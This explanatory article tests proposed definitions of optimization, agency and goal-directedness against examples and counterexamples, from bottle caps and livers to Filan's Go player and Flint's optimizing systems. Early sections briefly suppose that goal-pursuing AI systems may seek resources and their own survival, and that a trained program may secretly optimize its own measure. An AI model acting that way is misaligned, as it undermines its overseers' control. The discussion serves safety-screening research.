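# Testing definitions of optimization and agency against examples and counterexamples

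## What is being defined, and the steps of a test by cases

People call something an *optimizer* when it pushes some part of the world towards outcomes that score well by some measure, and an *agent* when it acts in pursuit of goals. They use *goal-directedness* to mean the degree to which a system's behaviour revolves around bringing about some outcome. Researchers in AI safety, biology and the philosophy of mind rely on all three terms but have not agreed on a definition for any of them. According to *Defining optimization*, a wiki page on agent foundations (the attempt to work out mathematically what agents are), people tend to feel that they "know it when they see it" but struggle to say what optimization is.

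Researchers try proposed definitions of optimization and agency on particular systems, real or imagined, such as a thermostat, a ball in a valley, an ant colony or a language model. Each system is a *test case*, and the result of applying a definition to it is a *verdict*, which may be yes, no or a degree. When the verdict looks wrong, researchers usually repair the definition or drop it.

A route planner is a simple example of an optimizer. It compares the routes between two towns on a road map and picks the shortest. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an agent that is a firm setting its price to maximise profit. If customers became more sensitive to price and the firm found out, it would probably change its price. A mouse in a maze illustrates goal-directedness, which comes in degrees. A mouse that wanders at random shows none towards the cheese,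 a mouse that heads for the cheese from every corner shows a great deal, and most mice fall in between.

The three words have overlapping but different meanings. A program that finds the square root of 2 by repeated small corrections counts as optimizing under some definitions, but few people would say it has a goal.

### Why people want a definition

One reason is prediction. Hardly anyone can predict the next move of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, but *Literature Review on Goal-Directedness* points out that an observer who models it as trying to win can predict how the game will end.

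Another use of a definition is to recognize a dangerous program before running it. Suppose that engineers train a program to do well at some task, and the resulting program searches for actions that score well on a measure of its own. The same actions may score well on both measures throughout training but not afterwards. A definition that can be checked against the program's code would let engineers detect this risk in advance. Kenton and colleagues add that a system that competently pursues almost any goal may also pursue resources and its own survival, since both help with most goals.

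*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) warns that people who infer agency from outward behaviour alone can mistake mimicry for agency, and then assign blame or moral standing to systems that warrant neither.

A single definition may not serve all of these. Someone who only wants predictions can call a thing an agent whenever it helps, while a court that did so would blame the wrong parties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) makes the general point that the standard for a definition depends on its purpose. In its examples, a boundary commission wants precision, a supreme court wants fairness, and a chemist wants accuracy.

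### Behaviour, structure and the intentional stance

A *behavioural definition* depends only on what a system does or would do, while a *structural definition* depends on how it works inside. For example, two Go programs might be equally strong, though one plays out thousands of continuations before each move and the other picks its move in a single pass through a trained network. Both are optimizers if the word means "reliably wins", but only the first is if it means "searches through options and keeps the best".

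The same split appears in simpler machines. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* gives the example of automata, abstract machines that step from state to state as they read input. A deterministic automaton has exactly one next step for each input, while a non-deterministic one may have several. A deterministic automaton that emulates a non-deterministic one is non-deterministic in its behaviour and deterministic in its mechanism. Both descriptions are correct, because "deterministic" can describe either behaviour or mechanism, and the two usually match.

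The phrase "or would do" matters a great deal for behavioural definitions. Kenton and colleagues compare their firm with a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe. The rock stops the water almost as well as possible, but it would not adapt if the pipe were wider. They therefore define an agent as a system that would change how it chooses actions if those actions had different effects. An observer can establish this only by experiment or by reasoning about what an experiment would show. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* also proposes tests by intervention, but with the more structural aim of distinguishing the mere appearance of a goal from a mechanism that stores one.

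Dennett's *True Believers* (1981) gives the best-known behavioural account, describing three strategies for predicting what a thing will do. An observer who takes the *physical stance* applies the laws of physics to the thing's physical makeup. An observer who takes the *design stance* assumes that the thing will work as designed, and can therefore predict when an alarm clock will ring without opening it. An observer who takes the *intentional stance* treats the thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its place in the world, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs and desires. Dennett claims that any system whose behaviour this last strategy predicts reliably and extensively really has beliefs and desires. He extends this treatment even to thermostats, though with some irony.

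Dennett also raises a counterexample to his own account. The lectern in his lecture room can be described as a rational agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilized world and wants above all to stay there. This description correctly predicts that the lectern will stay put. If a correct prediction were enough, everything would have goals. Dennett answers that the strategy has to give the observer predictive power they did not already have. Everybody already knew the lectern would stay put, and chose the beliefs and desires to fit.

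This answer raises the question of whose predictive power counts. Robert Nozick imagined Martians who could predict human beings particle by particle and would not need the intentional stance, which suggests that people might be agents only to less capable observers. Dennett disagrees. He argues that Martians who tracked every finger movement of a stockbroker ordering 500 shares would still miss that indefinitely many other movements could have placed the same order, a pattern that exists whether or not anyone looks for it. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because a measurement only shows how well some formal model fits the system. The two positions are closer than they sound, since Dennett also relies on how well a model fits, but he treats that fit as a fact about the world, while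 Rajcic and Søgaard stress that somebody first had to choose the model.

### The steps of the test

Few researchers set the procedure out in full, but the careful ones do most of the following, in roughly this order.

1. State what the definition is for. The author of *Applications for Deconfusing Goal-Directedness* had earlier argued for starting from philosophical intuitions, and there retracts the view in favour of starting from uses. One use is to pick out the systems that could come to seek resources or self-preservation. A system low in goal-directedness should then never show such tendencies, which already gives a definition something to fail at.

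2. Word the definition so that it returns a verdict without further judgement. Two people who apply it separately should get the same answer. "Better explained by goals" does not pass: *Literature Review on Goal-Directedness* asks whether "better" refers to accuracy, to computing cost or to both, and how many errors are too many. The tester must also fix the *frame*, meaning the system's boundary, the variables, the candidate goals and what counts as adapting. Leave the candidate goals open and everything passes, because one can always write down a goal that scores 1 for exactly what the system did and 0 for anything else.

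3. Collect the cases. Clear positives are systems that any sensible definition should include, such as a person shopping for dinner. Clear negatives are systems that it should exclude, such as a rock, or the cap on a water bottle, which keeps the water in without trying to. Borderline cases are those on which thoughtful people differ or hesitate. A *matched pair* consists of two cases that are alike except in one feature, so that a difference in verdict shows what the definition responds to.

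4. Write down the expected verdicts before applying the definition. Anyone who has just watched a favourite definition call a bottle cap an optimizer will start to find something rather purposeful about bottle caps. Where people disagree, record the disagreement. For *A Matter of Time* (2026), a target that a designer has assigned to a machine does not make the machine goal-directed, because the most basic goal has to come from the system's own effort to stay in existence. On that view a chess program belongs among the negatives, where few AI researchers would put it.

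5. Run the definition on every case and note each mismatch. If the verdicts are degrees, compare the order: the mouse that heads for the cheese should come out above the mouse that wanders. Some pairs may have no order at all, and *Literature Review on Goal-Directedness* leaves open whether goal-directedness forms a single scale.

6. Describe each case in another legitimate way, with different variables or a different boundary, and run the definition again. A verdict that flips belongs partly to the description.

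7. Decide what to do about the mismatches. Dennett repaired his definition after the lectern. The tester can also narrow the definition's scope, drop it, or accept the odd verdict, though accepting one is only reasonable for a definition that does well on most of the other cases.

Good matched pairs are hard to find. The firm and the rock differ in many ways besides adaptability. An involuntary tremor and a deliberate wave are more closely matched, since the same arm can make nearly the same movement in both. Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde exclude the tremor from agency because it cannot succeed or fail by any standard of the person's own.

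Adding a toy to an example from Kenton and colleagues gives another tight pair. In their example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares and chooses left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes where it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. Choosing right therefore wins the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and choosing left wins it with probability 0.30. As long as these odds hold, a wind-up mouse that always chooses right can't be distinguished from the live mouse by its choices. If the odds are swapped, so that the cheese is usually on the left, and the live mouse learns of the change, it switches to left and still wins the cheese with probability 0.70. The toy keeps choosing right, and its probability of winning falls to 0.30.

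### What a counterexample refutes

A *false positive* is a case that a definition wrongly includes, and a *false negative* is one that it wrongly excludes. The definition is wrong about a case when it contradicts people's considered judgement, the one they keep after thinking the case over. *Literature Review on Goal-Directedness* takes up a suggestion by Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, that such judgements play the role in philosophy that experimental data play in science. The comparison is fair for obvious cases but weaker for borderline ones, where people judge the same case differently.

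A universal definition of an optimizer claims that everything that meets its condition is an optimizer and that every optimizer meets the condition. One false positive refutes the first claim and one false negative refutes the second, however many other cases the definition gets right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes definitions with no actual counterexamples from definitions with no possible ones. An engineer who screens existing programs needs only the first kind and can ignore a thought experiment about a lookup table larger than the galaxy, but a philosopher who claims to have found what agency is has to account for it.

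A rule of thumb is a much weaker claim than a definition, so a single exception does not refute it. Its value depends on how often it errs and how serious the errors are. Suppose a reviewer screens 1,000 programs, 20 of them dangerous, with a rule that catches 95 per cent of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest. The reviewer catches 19 dangerous programs, misses 1 and flags 49 harmless ones. Whether the rule is good depends on how much harm the missed program could do and how much the 49 needless inspections would cost.

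Some definitions are not meant to match existing usage. A pure stipulation gives a word a new meaning, so a mismatch with the old meaning does not make it wrong. An *explication*, Rudolf Carnap's term for a more exact concept that replaces a vague one for some purpose, must fit the central uses of the word but may depart from the others.

### The steps applied to a poor definition

Suppose the definition "anything that ends up in the same state every time is an optimizer" is meant to help a safety reviewer find systems that steer towards an outcome.

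The wording doesn't specify what counts as a "state" or as "every time". In a usable version, the tester starts the system under ten different conditions, waits for a period fixed in advance, and answers yes if all ten runs finish in the same state. The cases are the firm, the rock, the live mouse, the wind-up mouse, a cup of coffee cooling in a room at 20 °C, and a ball in a bowl. The mice run on a dry floor this time, with the cheese on the left in five runs and on the right in the other five, and the live mouse can smell it. The firm and the live mouse should count as optimizers, while the rock, the wind-up mouse and the coffee should not. The ball is borderline, so its expected verdict is left open.

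| System | Expected | First description of the end state | Verdict | Second description | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm, ten markets | yes | the price it charges | no | whether another price would earn more | yes |
| Rock in a pipe | no | whether water gets past, at ten pressures | yes | whether water gets past, in ten widths of pipe | no |
| Live mouse | yes | the square it stops on | no | whether it has the cheese | yes |
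| Wind-up mouse | no | the square it stops on | yes | whether it has the cheese | no |
| Cup of coffee | no | temperature to the nearest degree | yes | position of every molecule | no |
| Ball in a bowl | open | where it comes to rest | yes | which side faces up | no |

The coffee example shows how easily a system can pass. Suppose the ten cups start between 50 and 90 °C in a 20 °C room, and each cup's gap to room temperature halves every 15 minutes. After two hours the largest gap has shrunk from 70 degrees to 70/256, or about 0.3, and all ten thermometers read 20 °C to the nearest degree.

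Under the first description, the definition misclassifies all five clear cases, with three false positives and two false negatives. The live mouse stops on different squares because it tracks the cheese, whereas the toy always stops on the same square because it tracks nothing. Judging by whether the end state stays the same therefore favors rigid behavior, which is nearly the opposite of what the reviewer is looking for.

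On the second description, the definition gets all five right, as the last column shows, but only because of the choice of variables, which the sharpened wording still leaves to judgement. Whoever chose "whether it has the cheese" as the variable had already decided what the mouse was after. A reviewer faced with an unfamiliar program does not know what it is after, and wanted the definition in order to find out.

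The ball is not evidence for or against the definition. Physicists would call its resting place an attractor, a state towards which a system moves from many starting points, and *Defining optimization* allows attractors to count as optimizers, though boring ones. The reviewer could reasonably treat the ball this way, and the coffee too if having to inspect hot drinks were acceptable. But this would not fix the definition's exclusion of the firm and the live mouse on the first description. These are exactly the kind of system the reviewer most needs to catch, so the definition has to be rejected. A replacement would have to specify in advance which variables count, and take into account what the system does when the world around it changes.

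## Testing definitions based on the difference a system makes

Several definitions of optimization compare what happens when a system is present with what would have happened if it had been missing or had done something random. They count the system as an optimizer if the difference is large. A good route planner, for example, gets its user to the destination sooner than turning at random would.

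### Yudkowsky's measure in bits

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, put a number on the difference in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). His calculation needs a ranking of the possible outcomes by the preferences of the supposed optimizer, and a way of counting those outcomes or weighting them by probability. An observer takes the outcome that actually occurred, works out what share of all outcomes rank at least as high, and converts the share to bits:

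optimization power = −log₂(share of outcomes at least as good as the actual one)

Suppose there are 1,024 equally likely outcomes. If the best one occurs, the share of outcomes at least as good is 1/1,024 and the score is 10 bits. If the fourth best occurs, the share is 4/1,024, or 1/256, and the score is 8 bits. Each extra bit halves the share. Yudkowsky uses logarithms because the shares for most optimizers are too small to write conveniently as fractions. For example, someone who shuffled the letters of a book at random would need far more than a trillion tries to produce a play as good as Shakespeare's.

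The score reflects only how small the target is, not how much work went into hitting it. A commenter on the essay imagined an AI whose only goal is that a certain coin should not land heads on its next flip. The AI vaporizes the coin, then builds a shell of machinery around a star to power a search for any sign that the coin survived. All this scores about 1 bit, because a fair coin would have failed to land heads half the time anyway. The score also depends on how the observer counts the outcomes. *Optimisation Measures* (2023) looked for a theory of optimization that would relate to preferences as Claude Shannon's information theory relates to probabilities, and reported evidence that this approach is not promising.

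The share is meant as the probability of an outcome this good if no optimization were going on. A high score therefore means that the outcome would be very unlikely without an optimizer, and Yudkowsky takes it as strong evidence that there is one. Another commenter pointed out that this inference can fail. If any optimizer that might be at work would achieve at least 100 bits, then a 10-bit outcome is evidence against an optimizer, even though an outcome that good would happen by chance only once in 1,024 tries.

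Besides a high score, Yudkowsky sets two conditions for calling something an optimizer, which he illustrates with coins. The first is that stating the optimizer's goal and power must shorten the description of what happens. If a coin comes up in some random-looking order over 30 flips, anyone can claim that a mind wanted exactly that order, and the result then scores 30 bits. But writing the order down also takes 30 bits, so stating the supposed goal doesn't shorten the description. A coin that always lands heads meets this condition, since "it wants heads" is short and predicts every flip. The second condition is that no better description leaves out optimization. The always-heads coin fails it because "it always lands heads" predicts just as much without attributing a want to the coin.

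The second condition serves a similar purpose to Dennett's answer about the lectern and has a similar drawback. Yudkowsky accepts that it concerns the observer's knowledge more than the system's physics, so a powerful enough mind, like Nozick's Martians, might not need to mention human goals.

### The bottle cap

In 2018 Daniel Filan, an AI alignment researcher, criticized a simpler definition of the same type. Under that definition, a system optimizes a quantity to the extent that the quantity is much higher than it would be if the system did not exist or were doing some other random thing.

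Filan's first counterexample, which his colleague Abram Demski suggested in conversation, is a water bottle's cap. Without the cap, or with a loose or punctured one, the water is likely to evaporate or spill. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 uncapped bottles would still be full after a year, while nearly every capped one would be. A full bottle then scores −log₂(1/1,000), or about 10 bits, so the simple definition counts the cap as an optimizer, and quite a good one. Filan replies that the cap is just a rigid object, and that the optimizer was whoever designed it to keep the water in.

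He concedes that the example does not work against Yudkowsky's full definition. "A rigid object of a certain shape" describes the cap more simply than any description of its aim, so the cap fails the second condition, as the coin does.

But Filan is uncomfortable with this answer. Some programs pursue a goal imperfectly, in complicated ways that anyone with the source code can predict exactly. He thinks they should still count as optimizers, yet for someone reading the code, the code is always a better description than "it wants to win". One commenter accepted this consequence, arguing that bubbles in boiling water are born, travel, grow, split and die much as bacteria do, and that people deny bubbles are agents only because they understand how bubbles work. Filan answered with the UCB algorithm, a standard method for choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. It keeps an estimate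 of each machine's payout, adds a bonus for machines it has tried less often, and plays the machine with the highest total. Filan can follow every step and rebuild the algorithm himself, and it still seems to him to be optimizing.

The escape also defeats Filan's purpose in wanting a definition. He wants engineers to be able to tell from a trained program's source code, without the danger of running it, whether it optimizes for a measure of its own. A definition that applies only to systems whose behaviour nobody can work out mechanically is useless to engineers who can work it out from the code. Filan suggests that a better definition would refer to the steps a system carries out. Gradient ascent, for example, counts as optimization because one can see that each step improves its objective a little. In a later review of his argument, he wrote that, to his knowledge, nobody had yet produced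 such a definition.

### The liver and the bank balance

Filan's second counterexample, his liver, is meant to answer the objection that the cap is too simple. The liver is complicated and hard to describe. If it were missing or worked very differently, he would die and stop earning, so his bank balance would be much lower. Suppose that one in a million random rearrangements of the liver's tissue would keep him alive and earning. Measured by its effect on his balance, the liver would then score about 20 bits, twice the cap's score. It is also hard to think of anything the liver could do, given the rest of his body, that would make him much richer. Yet it seems wrong to say that the liver is optimizing his bank balance, because the money is a side effect of breaking down toxins, making proteins and helping with digestion.

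One way to support this judgement is to change how the liver affects Filan's money. Suppose he takes out an insurance policy that pays more for liver disease than he could ever earn. A liver that optimized for money would now fail, whereas a real one would go on filtering blood. Kenton and colleagues apply this test to their rock. The simple definition leaves it out, because it compares the liver with no liver under a single set of circumstances.

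Filan counts a definition by Caspar Oesterheld among those that his examples threaten. Oesterheld (2015), in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, wanted to say what any physical structure prefers, so that an ethical theory could add the preferences up. He starts from how one might study a very odd organism. Put it in different environments and see which quantities it increases. Then discount the quantities that would have risen anyway, such as entropy, and those that are very complex or specific. He turns this into a formula with Bayes' theorem:

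P(goal | structure) = P(structure | goal) × P(goal) / P(structure)

P(structure | goal) is the probability that a roughly rational chooser with that goal would have picked this structure. P(goal) is the goal's prior probability, which is higher for goals that take fewer symbols to describe.

Suppose a bottle cap is one of 1,000 possible pieces of plastic, 10 of which seal the bottle. A chooser who wants to keep the water in picks each of those 10 with probability 0.1, while a chooser who doesn't care picks each with probability 0.001. If the goal of keeping the water in starts with a probability of 0.01 and indifference with 0.99, seeing that the cap is one of the 10 raises the probability of that goal to 0.1 × 0.01 / (0.1 × 0.01 + 0.001 × 0.99), or about 0.50. The cap would not make a goal of increasing entropy more likely relative to indifference, because all 1,000 pieces serve that goal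 about equally well.

The result is different for the liver, because the livers that are good for staying alive are much the same as those that are good for getting rich. The two goals therefore have about the same P(structure | goal), and the choice between them depends on P(goal). A definition of "bank balance" has to mention banks. If that makes it 20 bits longer than a definition of "this body stays alive", and each extra bit halves the prior probability, then the bank balance is about a million times less probable as the liver's goal. This is close to Filan's view, since he allows that the liver sort of optimizes some aspects of digestion. However, the result depends on the language used to define the goals, and Oesterheld says that these prior probabilities are ultimately subjective.

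So a preference for simple goals settles which goal to assign to the liver, but not whether the cap has a goal at all. Oesterheld deliberately treats "this is the structure's goal" and "this was the goal of whoever chose the structure" as the same hypothesis. That may be adequate for his ethics, where he needs some way to infer preferences from matter, but it removes the distinction between a cap and its designer that Filan wants a definition to draw.

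### Designers and hostile environments

A commenter on Filan's argument tried to keep that distinction by suggesting that making a large difference to a quantity may show only that a system is *downstream* of something that optimizes that quantity. The cap and the liver are both products of an optimizer, since a human designed the cap and evolution produced the liver.

Filan answered that the repaired definition is still too broad. Without the Earth's crust there would be no Holiday Inns, so the crust would be downstream of an optimizer of the number of Holiday Inns. The commenter then required the system to be a causal result of the optimizer, which excludes the crust because no optimizer of hotels produced it. The liver is harder to exclude because evolution did produce it, and evolution's target of leaving many descendants has much to do with Filan being alive to earn money. The commenter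 suggested that the liver affects the bank balance only through health, so an observer should call it a health optimizer. But by the same reasoning, the liver affects health only through particular chemical reactions, so an observer should call it an optimizer of those reactions. To avoid classifying everything as an optimizer of its immediate physical effects, the commenter proposed a penalty for complicated descriptions. With that penalty, "keeps him healthy" is the better description for most people, while a list of chemical functions is better for a physician. The classification then depends on the observer's education, which is a serious drawback in a definition that engineers are supposed to check against code.

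Another commenter proposed that an optimizer succeeds in many environments, including hostile ones, while a mere object succeeds in few. An ordinary bottle cap stays on in a fairly narrow set of circumstances. A superintelligent cap with manufacturing arms and the goal of staying on would do so even when people tried to unscrew it.

This is an improvement because it depends on what would happen if the world were different, and it gives degrees where the simple definition often failed to give a sensible yes or no. But a system can also succeed in a wider range of environments just by being tough. A bottle welded inside a steel vault will keep its water through fires, floods and most burglars, while a six-year-old told to guard an open bottle will lose it to the first adult who wants a drink. Counting environments ranks the vault far above the child, though only the child is trying. The child,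 unlike the vault, responds to what happens, for instance by picking the bottle up after someone knocks it over. Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) makes recovery from disturbances central and handles the cap and liver examples on that basis.

### The Go player and the master

The cap and the liver are false positives. In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, Filan adds a false negative. He imagines playing Go well by thinking through what would happen after various moves and choosing those that make a win more likely. Unknown to him, the Go master Shin Jinseo is standing behind him. If Filan died, vanished or started to play very badly, Shin would take over and do better.

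Suppose Filan wins 70 per cent of such games and Shin would win 99 per cent. Removing Filan then raises his side's chance of winning, so the simple definition wrongly implies that he is not optimizing for a win. His presence raises the chance of a loss from 1 to 30 per cent. If a thirtyfold increase counts as large, the definition also wrongly implies that he is optimizing to lose.

The same game without Shin is a closely matched comparison. If a player who moved at random would win 1 game in 1,000, Filan's presence raises the chance of winning from 0.001 to 0.70, and the definition correctly classifies him as an optimizer. His thoughts and moves can be identical in the two games, so the classification depends entirely on whether Shin is present, even though Shin never plays.

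Filan took the structure from an argument that goes back to the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. It challenges a principle many people find obvious, that a person is morally responsible for an act only if she could have done otherwise. Suppose Alice decides to shoot Bob and does so. A neuroscientist has secretly put a chip in her brain that would force her to shoot if she decided against it. The chip never activates, because she makes the decision herself. She seems fully responsible, although she could not have avoided shooting him. Like Shin, the chip affects only what would have happened otherwise.

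Whether the case also refutes Yudkowsky's measure depends on which optimizers the measure's wording removes. *[SEQ RERUN] Measuring Optimization Power* reprints a wiki summary that bases the measure on how improbable success would be "if that process were not present". This removes only Filan, so Shin plays and a win is worth −log₂(0.99), or about 0.01 bits. In his own text, Yudkowsky imagines that there are no optimization processes around at all, which removes Shin and the opponent too. Two players who move at random each win about half the time, so a win is worth only 1 bit. To get the sensible figure of about 10 bits, the observer has to remove Filan and Shin but keep the opponent. That requires already knowing which things in the room are optimizers and what each is for, and a definition of an optimizer was supposed to supply this knowledge.

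A commenter defends the difference test by arguing that Filan has misdescribed the player's goal. If the player only wanted his side to win, then playing on instead of giving Shin the seat would be a failure. But most players want to win *by their own moves*, or to have fun. Nobody else can achieve those goals for Filan, so removing him reduces the chance of success to zero, and the definition gives the right result. The commenter recognizes that redescribing goals could explain away any counterexample if every candidate goal were allowed, and proposes favouring simple goals, much as Oesterheld does.

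This works well for a player who knows about Shin and chooses to keep his seat, but less well for Filan's player, who doesn't know Shin is there. He might care only about his team's result and be doing everything he sensibly could to secure it. The commenter admits this difficulty and gives a starker example. A woman has lived all her life in a room with one button. People outside have told her that pressing it creates beautiful paintings, and have given her exhaustive proof, but they were lying and the button destroys paintings. She loves paintings, so she presses it often. Under a definition based only on the difference she makes, her goal would be to destroy them.

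The commenter proposes fixing this by averaging over all the worlds in which she could have had the same evidence. If the button creates a painting in 99 of every 100 such worlds and destroys one in the other, each press adds 0.98 paintings on average, and the definition assigns her the right goal. The definition also gives the right result for the Go player, because very few people who see what he sees at the board have a master waiting behind them.

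But someone has to assign probabilities to the different worlds. If the observer uses one set of probabilities for every system, a system that started from different ones will look foolish or seem to have goals it doesn't have. To use the system's own probabilities, the observer must first extract them from the system, along with the terms in which it represents the world. The commenter regards finding those terms, known as *ontology identification*, as the core problem. Comparing the world with and without the system can't reveal them, because the woman who loves paintings would press the button as often, and destroy as many paintings, as a woman who hates paintings and knows the truth about the button.

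## Testing definitions based on convergence to a target

Flint's *The ground of optimization* defines an *optimizing system* as a physical system that, left to itself, tends to move towards a small set of configurations, the *target set*, from anywhere in a larger set, the *basin of attraction*. It must also keep moving towards the same target set when something disturbs it on the way. The system includes both whatever does the optimizing and whatever it acts on. This definition doesn't require comparing the world with an optimizer to the world without it.

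The Go player with a master, Shin Jinseo, behind him is an easy case under this definition. The room as a whole tends towards a win for the player's side, and Shin's presence strengthens that tendency because his side would still win even if the player died.

Flint's first example is a program that finds the square root of 2. It starts with an estimate x and repeatedly subtracts a small multiple of 4x(x² − 2), which is the slope of (x² − 2)². If the multiple is 0.05 and the first estimate is 1, the next three estimates are 1.2, 1.334 and 1.393. If someone then overwrites the estimate with 1.8, the next two are 1.354 and 1.399, and the program still reaches the right answer. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer if someone overwrote their data while they were running.

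Flint takes the basin to be every number the computer can store, which is too large. His code changes the estimate at each step by 0.001 times the slope. A first estimate of −1 therefore leads to −√2, and a first estimate of 0 stays at 0 because the slope there is zero. A first estimate of 25 jumps to about −37, then to about 170, and keeps growing in magnitude. Any start between 0 and about 15.8 reaches √2, so the program still passes, but a tester has to look for the edge of a basin rather than assume it.

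### A ball in a valley

A valley can be modeled as a row of 100 cells that slope down from both ends to cell 50. A ball dropped in any cell rolls to cell 50, and rolls back if it is kicked to cell 90. The basin has 100 cells and the target set has one, so Flint counts the valley and ball as an optimizing system, though a weak one.

If there is a wall between cells 30 and 31, a ball that starts in cells 1 to 30 stops at the wall, and the basin shrinks to 70 cells. A robot that lifts the ball over walls restores the basin to 100 cells. The robot makes a difference only when something blocks the ball. Without a wall, the ball ends up in 1 cell out of 100 with or without the robot, and a score based only on the size of the target is −log₂(1/100), or about 6.6 bits, either way.

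Flint calls this *robustness*, meaning how many kinds of disturbance a system can absorb and how large they can be. On its own, the ball still reaches cell 50 if its position or speed changes, but not if a wall is in the way, and a cube put in its place wouldn't reach the cell either. Since robustness comes in degrees, Flint treats optimization as a matter of degree too.

His second measure, *duality*, is how clearly the system divides into an engine that optimizes and an object that it acts on. The robot and the ball divide clearly, unlike the ball and the valley. Flint suggests that highly dual systems tolerate disturbances to the object but break easily when someone tampers with the engine. A commenter objected that a well-built AI would survive the loss of a server or a corrupted disk and still clearly be the engine. Flint agreed that duality is a poor test of whether a system contains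 something like an AI.

A system is *retargetable* if a microscopic change can give it a different target while leaving it an optimizing system. Suppose the robot stores its destination as a seven-digit binary number, and the destination is cell 50, or 0110010. Flipping the second digit gives 0010010, which is 18, so the robot now carries every ball to cell 18. Without a robot, someone would have to dig a new valley to make the balls end up there, which is not a microscopic change.

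Robustness is harder to measure than these examples suggest. The robot makes the system robust to walls, but it also adds thousands of places where one flipped digit could stop the system from working. Few changes that small would stop a ball from rolling downhill. A commenter compared an AI with a metal bar whose temperature evens out along its length. The bar still conducts heat after losing a sliver of metal, but losing a sliver of its computer might disable the AI. To rank the AI above the bar, an observer has to give some disturbances more weight than others. Another commenter argued that nobody can choose sensible weights without already knowing which part of the system does the optimizing.

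### The tree, the satellite, the billiard table and the bottle

Flint imagines a sealed cube of soil and air, 100 metres on each side, with one tree in it. Nearly all possible arrangements of the atoms in the cube are a thin uniform gas. A tiny fraction include a living tree, whether full-grown or still a seed, and these are the basin. The target set is the arrangements in which the tree has reached its full size. The tree still grows toward full size after losing leaves, a branch or its whole trunk, so it meets the definition.

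The tree is not dual, however. Its DNA is not a separate part that does the optimizing, because every cell has its own copy, altering a few copies changes little, and DNA does nothing without the rest of the cell. Natural selection is not that part either, because it produced the tree but is not in the cube. To retarget the tree, say towards leaves of another shape, someone would have to edit the genes in all its cells at once.

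A satellite doesn't count as an optimizing system because a push leaves it in a new orbit, with no tendency to return to the old one. Flint later contradicts this verdict by giving a satellite as an example of a system that settles into a stable loop, but the verdict is right if nothing slows the satellite down. A commenter pointed out that thin air slows real satellites, so they tend to end up as scorched junk on the ground. A satellite with thrusters tends to return to its orbit. If the junk is the target, the air belongs to the optimizing system and the thrusters are a disturbance. These roles are reversed if the orbit is the target.

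Flint again says that a billiard table with the balls in motion is not an optimizing system. Moving one ball changes where they all come to rest, so there is no arrangement that they reach despite disturbances. The same commenter imagined a table with pockets but no friction, which does qualify because the balls keep moving until each drops into a pocket, apart from any that fall into a repeating path. The commenter then treated friction on an ordinary table as only a disturbance, which would make that table an optimizing system that seldom finishes. This doesn't work, because Flint requires the tendency to survive disturbances, and friction usually ends it.

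But an ordinary table can pass more simply if the target is "every ball is at rest". The balls come to rest from any starting positions and speeds, even if someone moves one of them halfway through. Flint's verdict holds only for targets that specify where the balls lie.

His verdict on the capped bottle is more secure. He treats the basin and the target set as the same set, all arrangements with the water inside, so the target set isn't smaller than the basin. The commenter replied that a tester could also include arrangements with water outside the bottle in the basin. An ordinary cap fails even then, since a molecule placed outside the bottle has no tendency to return. A cap that let molecules in but never out would pass, because it would gather all the water in a sealed room. Such a cap would need a power source, or it would break the second law of thermodynamics. Flint's definition therefore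 distinguishes a cap that collects water from an ordinary one that only holds it.

### Why Flint gives no verdict on the liver

A person who wants money, together with the surrounding economy, is an optimizing system by Flint's definition, because the person can overcome many obstacles and still end up with a high bank balance. The person's liver is a necessary part of that system, but Flint refuses to say whether it does the optimizing, because he thinks the question assumes a division that need not exist. He compares the question to asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting, or whether the fuel pump is the part of a car that really makes it move. He would drop the question "is this an optimizer?" and ask only about whole systems.

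Filan rejected the claim that the question has no answer. He replied that a liver clearly is an optimizer, since it performs its tasks reliably and keeps conditions in the body stable, but his original point was that it does not optimize his income. Flint could reach a similar result by drawing a smaller boundary around the liver and the blood it regulates, but this would not explain why income is the wrong target for the liver in the larger system.

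A commenter proposed a way to judge parts after all. An object *solves a task* if adding it to some surroundings turns them into an optimizing system for that task. This brings back the comparison between having the object and not having it, and with it the liver problem. A patient who lacks a liver can go back to getting rich after receiving one, so the liver solves the task of making money. The commenter noticed that accounting programs cause similar trouble, since a program and an accountant together produce correct accounts. He tentatively suggested requiring that the system reach its target even if the people in it behave differently. This excludes the accounting program and also the liver, because a patient who loses interest in money may not get rich even though the liver still filters blood.

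### Optimizers with no path or no destination

Some programs find the lowest point of a function by differentiating it and solving for where the slope is zero. Given x² − 6x + 11, such a program obtains 2x − 6 = 0 and returns 3. Gradient descent also returns 3, but it gets there through a series of estimates and recovers if someone overwrites one of them. The direct solver makes no estimates, and if someone changes 2x − 6 to 2x − 8 before the last step, it returns 4.

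Flint's definition thus classifies two programs differently even though they solve the same problem and give the same answer. The commenter who raised the case considered the direct solver an obvious optimizer, which makes its exclusion a false negative. He added that the problem "find the lowest point" does not mention time, so he would be surprised if a definition of optimization had to mention it.

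Another commenter answered that the computer's series of physical states could serve as the path, but this doesn't show that the computer recovers from disturbances. A better defence is to widen the boundary again. If an engineer checks the answer and reruns the solver whenever it is wrong, the engineer and the computer together do return to 3, and the solver is a component of an optimizing system, much like the fuel pump. But the definition then can't be used to classify the solver alone, which is what someone screening programs would want to do.

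Other optimizers keep trying to increase some quantity and have no fixed set of target states to reach. A traveller who wants to go as fast as possible will try to speed up no matter how fast they are already going, and Flint concedes that a bank balance has no upper limit. Several commenters therefore suggested replacing the target set with a ranking of states and asking whether the system keeps moving to higher-ranked states.

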